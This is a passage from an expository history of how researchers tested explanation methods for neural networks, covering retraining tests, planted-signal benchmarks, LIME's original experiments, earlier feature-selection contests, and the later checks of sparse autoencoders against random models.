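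The more common objection is that these networks are unlike trained ones, and Zhang and colleagues partly concede this. Each colour detector responds to exactly one of about 16.8 million colours, so it switches off if the red value changes by a single step, whereas a trained network usually responds more gradually. This abrupt response may make the test unusually hard for methods that rely on gradients. The designs also include no transformers.

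Zhang and colleagues defend the test as a way to catch failures. Developers present most attribution methods as suitable for any network of a given type, so one counterexample refutes that claim, although passing the test proves little. But a method that fails on a hand-built colour counter could still work on every network that a hospital would use. To address this, they applied the methods to VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and saw the same dependence on baselines and image patches. They could not tell which of the resulting maps were right because they did not know the correct attributions for VGG-16.

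## Why these tests came late

Researchers used gradients to explain classifiers for almost a decade before anyone retrained a network to check such explanations. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed using gradients to explain classifiers in general, and Simonyan and colleagues applied them to deep image networks in 2013. The table lists the main methods alongside the main tests.

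| Year | Methods | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Gradient explanations, Shapley values for single decisions | – |
| 2013 | Saliency maps for deep networks | – |
| 2014 | Guided backpropagation | – |
| 2015 | – | Deletion test |
| 2016 | LIME, Grad-CAM | LIME on models with known features |
| 2017 | Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP | Planted captions (published in 2018) |
| 2018 | – | Remove-and-retrain, randomized weights |
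| 2019 | – | Pasted objects |
| 2020 | – | Swapped backgrounds, backdoor triggers |
| 2021 | – | Reassigned labels that force reliance on the signal |

The delay was long only for the older methods. The gradient method was about eight years old when Kim and colleagues ran their test with planted captions, and guided backpropagation was four years old when Hooker and colleagues tested it. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad appeared in 2017, and Kim and colleagues tested them with captions that same year.

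### Known answers before deep learning

Checking importance scores against a known answer is much older than ROAR. In 2003, the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) hosted a contest in feature selection, the task of picking the useful columns from a table of data. The organisers added useless columns, called probes. One of the five datasets, Madelon, had 500 features. Five were informative, 15 were linear combinations of those five, and the other 480 were probes (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2008). Someone who chose 20 features at random would pick about 19 probes.

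According to *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, if two entries had similar error rates and used similar numbers of features, the one with fewer probes won. Guyon et al. (2004), in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, report 1,863 entries during development and 135 in the final round. They published the scoring software and the features that each participant had selected.

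Unlike the contest, a test of attribution methods has to judge an explanation by what the model uses. A probe has no connection to the label, so a list of features that includes one is wrong about the data. But a model can overfit to a probe, and a faithful explanation of that model should then include it.

In a similar episode, ecologists used Garson's algorithm, published in 1991, to rank a neural network's input variables by importance. A 2003 review compared eight such methods on real data, for which nobody knew the correct ranking. Olden, Joy and Death repeated the comparison in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (2004), using simulated data whose relationships they had set themselves. The best method's rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The others scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, the most widely used,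 scored lowest.

That test came 13 years after the algorithm, a longer delay than for any method in the table. Three years later, *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) introduced another method in the same journal and checked it on simulated data from the start. However, these methods rank variables for a whole network and do not explain single decisions. The correct answers also come from the data, so the test is valid only if the network learned the true relationships.

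Explanations of single decisions had early tests too. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* plots gradients on artificial data in its appendix and finds that they accurately follow the curved boundaries between classes. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) used eight artificial datasets, each with four to eight features, that they and a colleague had designed for testing explanations. In one, the label depended on whether an odd number of three features were 1, and in another every feature was irrelevant.

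They also described a flaw that Zhou and colleagues would point out in the deletion test 11 years later: if a model computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and both inputs are 1, hiding one at a time gives both a score of zero. Shapley values avoid this. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is 3/4 when both are hidden and 1 when at least one is visible. The difference of 1/4 is shared equally:

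$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

Štrumbelj and Kononenko distinguished between explaining a model and explaining the data. They let classifiers overfit the dataset of irrelevant features and argued that the explanations should show what the classifiers had learned, even though it was wrong. In 2009, they had computed explanations by retraining the classifier on every subset of the features. They gave up this method because it required the original training data and tied the explanation to one learning algorithm.

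Little of this could transfer directly to photographs. Eight features have only 256 subsets, but explaining one decision of a boosted classifier with 279 features took more than an hour, even with the faster 2010 method. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has about 150,000 input values. The 2010 experiments mainly measured how close the fast approximation came to exact Shapley values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko relied on examples and the opinion of oncologists to judge whether the explanations were useful.

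*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* had shown by 2014 that weights can mislead even in a linear model, because a suppressor variable can receive a large weight.

### What LIME's inventors tested

Ribeiro and colleagues included several tests with known answers in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. In the most direct one, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They limited these models to ten words per review, so they could see which words each model used. LIME then selected ten words for each review. On average, these included more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

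"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, concluded that LIME's explanations are faithful to the models, but its test was easy to pass for two reasons. The test measured only recall, so if a decision tree used four words, LIME would score 100% for listing those four and six irrelevant ones. LIME also explains predictions with a linear model, which has almost the same form as the logistic regression it had to explain.

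In another experiment, the team planted shortcuts by adding ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature occurred in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, but in the test data it occurred in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5. A simulated user looked at explanations from the validation data and chose the forest that seemed to depend less on the artificial features. The user chose the better forest more often with explanations from LIME than with those from a method that removes the most influential words one at a time.

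The simulated user recognised every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation, so the experiment did not test whether a person would notice them. In later studies, participants had to notice the shortcut themselves, and many failed.

The team also ran a test with people, using the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" and a second version trained after many such words were removed from the data. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%), but the cleaned version was more accurate on a new collection of web pages about the same topics (69.0% against 57.3%). Online workers who saw explanations were good at picking the cleaned version. They did best with LIME but also did well with the simpler word-removal method, so the result is better evidence for explanations of text in general than for LIME's accuracy.

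The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The team showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations.

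| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but 17 students already distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation. No control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Nobody rated a sound classifier either, so the experiment couldn't show whether LIME would also have made people distrust a good one. When Adebayo and colleagues added both comparisons in 2022, using SmoothGrad and other methods, the benefit of explanations was much smaller. Snow also fills much of a picture and is easy to name, unlike a faint tag or a blur.

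Ribeiro and colleagues had no known answer against which to check LIME's explanations of a complete deep image network. They used LIME to explain one photograph's classification, in which Google's Inception network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard. They judged this by its plausibility and took it as a sign that the network was behaving reasonably.

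Later tests did not overturn the results for text. LIME was among the more reliable methods in the experiments with planted words, although it was weaker on images. Its scores were also less stable than its inventors had suggested when they called it fairly robust to the noise from its random sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting the explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not ignore.

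### Possible causes of the delay

Tests with known answers existed before 2018, but a comparison of several popular methods on deep networks against a common standard came late. The researchers involved did not write a history of this delay, so the evidence about its causes is mostly indirect.

Many researchers wrote that no ground truth was available. Hooker and colleagues name this as the first obstacle to evaluation, and Yang and Kim say it makes attribution methods hard to measure. This is true of an ordinary photograph and an ordinary network, but Yang and Kim got around the problem in the same paper by building their own data, as the organisers of the 2003 contest had done. The belief did shape the research in at least one case, since Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they lacked a suitable empirical test.

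Stricter tests may also have seemed less urgent because researchers could already evaluate maps by showing a few convincing pictures or measuring how well the highlights matched an object's position. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that had introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences over seven years. One in three evaluated their methods only with selected examples. This is the strongest evidence for any of the proposed causes, because it documents a widespread habit. It doesn't prove that the habit caused the delay, since researchers may have relied on examples because they had nothing better.

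Inventors usually chose the tests for their own methods, and they had little reason to look for tests that their methods would fail. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way, and Samek's team found that a method some of them had helped invent performed best. Cai and colleagues observe that each of the many new methods came with claims of better performance.

However, the early tests came from within the field. Been Kim, a researcher at Google Brain, helped develop SmoothGrad and also the caption test, the experiments with randomized weights, ROAR and the pasted-object benchmark. Her involvement did not protect SmoothGrad, which did poorly under ROAR. But the two methods that did best were an unpublished variant of SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which also came from a paper she co-wrote. Her part in so much of this work suggests that few groups were pursuing it, so the timing may have depended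 on when those groups became interested.

Retraining tests came late partly because they require so much computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, with 32,000 training steps for each ImageNet network and 20,000 for each of the others, or about 65 million steps in total. Retraining also requires an attribution map for every training image, whereas a deletion test needs maps only for some test images. Cai and colleagues add that developers often start from a large pretrained network and lack the resources to repeat its original training.

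Researchers had enough computing power to run a smaller version of the retraining test much earlier. Testing one method and a random control on one dataset, with five levels of deletion and five runs each, requires training 50 networks, which can be small. Computing demands also can't explain why planted signals came late, since the caption test needed only four networks.

A lack of shared code made comparisons harder. Hooker and colleagues chose which methods to test partly by whether they had open-source code and consistent instructions, and released their own code so that others could add more methods. Yang and Kim also released their dataset and networks. Researchers soon adopted ROAR. Song and colleagues cite 11 papers that used it to compare attribution methods, five of them from 2019 or 2020. But the 2003 contest had public data and scoring software, and Ribeiro and colleagues published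 their experiment code in 2016, so sharing alone was not enough to establish a common test for deep networks.

The idea that researchers avoided negative results has the least evidence. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that readers could see the failure of many methods as "a negative result", and they present the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad as important progress. They may have expected a purely negative paper to be less welcome, but they may equally have seen their findings that way. Nobody knows how many earlier tests researchers ran but never published. The NeurIPS conference did accept both ROAR and the experiments with randomized weights, even though the main findings of both were unfavourable to popular methods.

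### Whether the delay recurred

Sparse autoencoders are a more recent tool for interpreting language models. Each one is a small network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal text or a particular programming language.

This time, tests with known answers came first. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested the technique on artificial data they had generated from known features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a small language model and, as a control in the same paper, to a model with random weights. Most of the features they could interpret in the random model responded to just one word or symbol. In 2024, Karvonen,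 Wright and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on models that play chess and Othello, where features can be checked against the known position on the board.

A broader comparison with random models followed in January 2025, about 15 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that automated interpretability ratings of features were similar for trained and random models. Guided backpropagation had failed in a similar way, drawing the same bird even after the network was randomized, and the output of both methods had looked meaningful to people. But it took researchers much less time to find the problem with sparse autoencoders, perhaps because they had learned from earlier failures to look for it.

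The tests themselves were also checked late. A NeurIPS reviewer complained in 2019 that Hooker and colleagues had not really evaluated ROAR. In 2022, Rong and colleagues measured how much the shape of a mask reveals about the class. Song and colleagues reported the bias towards blurry masks in 2023, and Cai and colleagues published their analysis of negative scores in 2025. By then, other researchers had been using ROAR to rank attribution methods for about six years.
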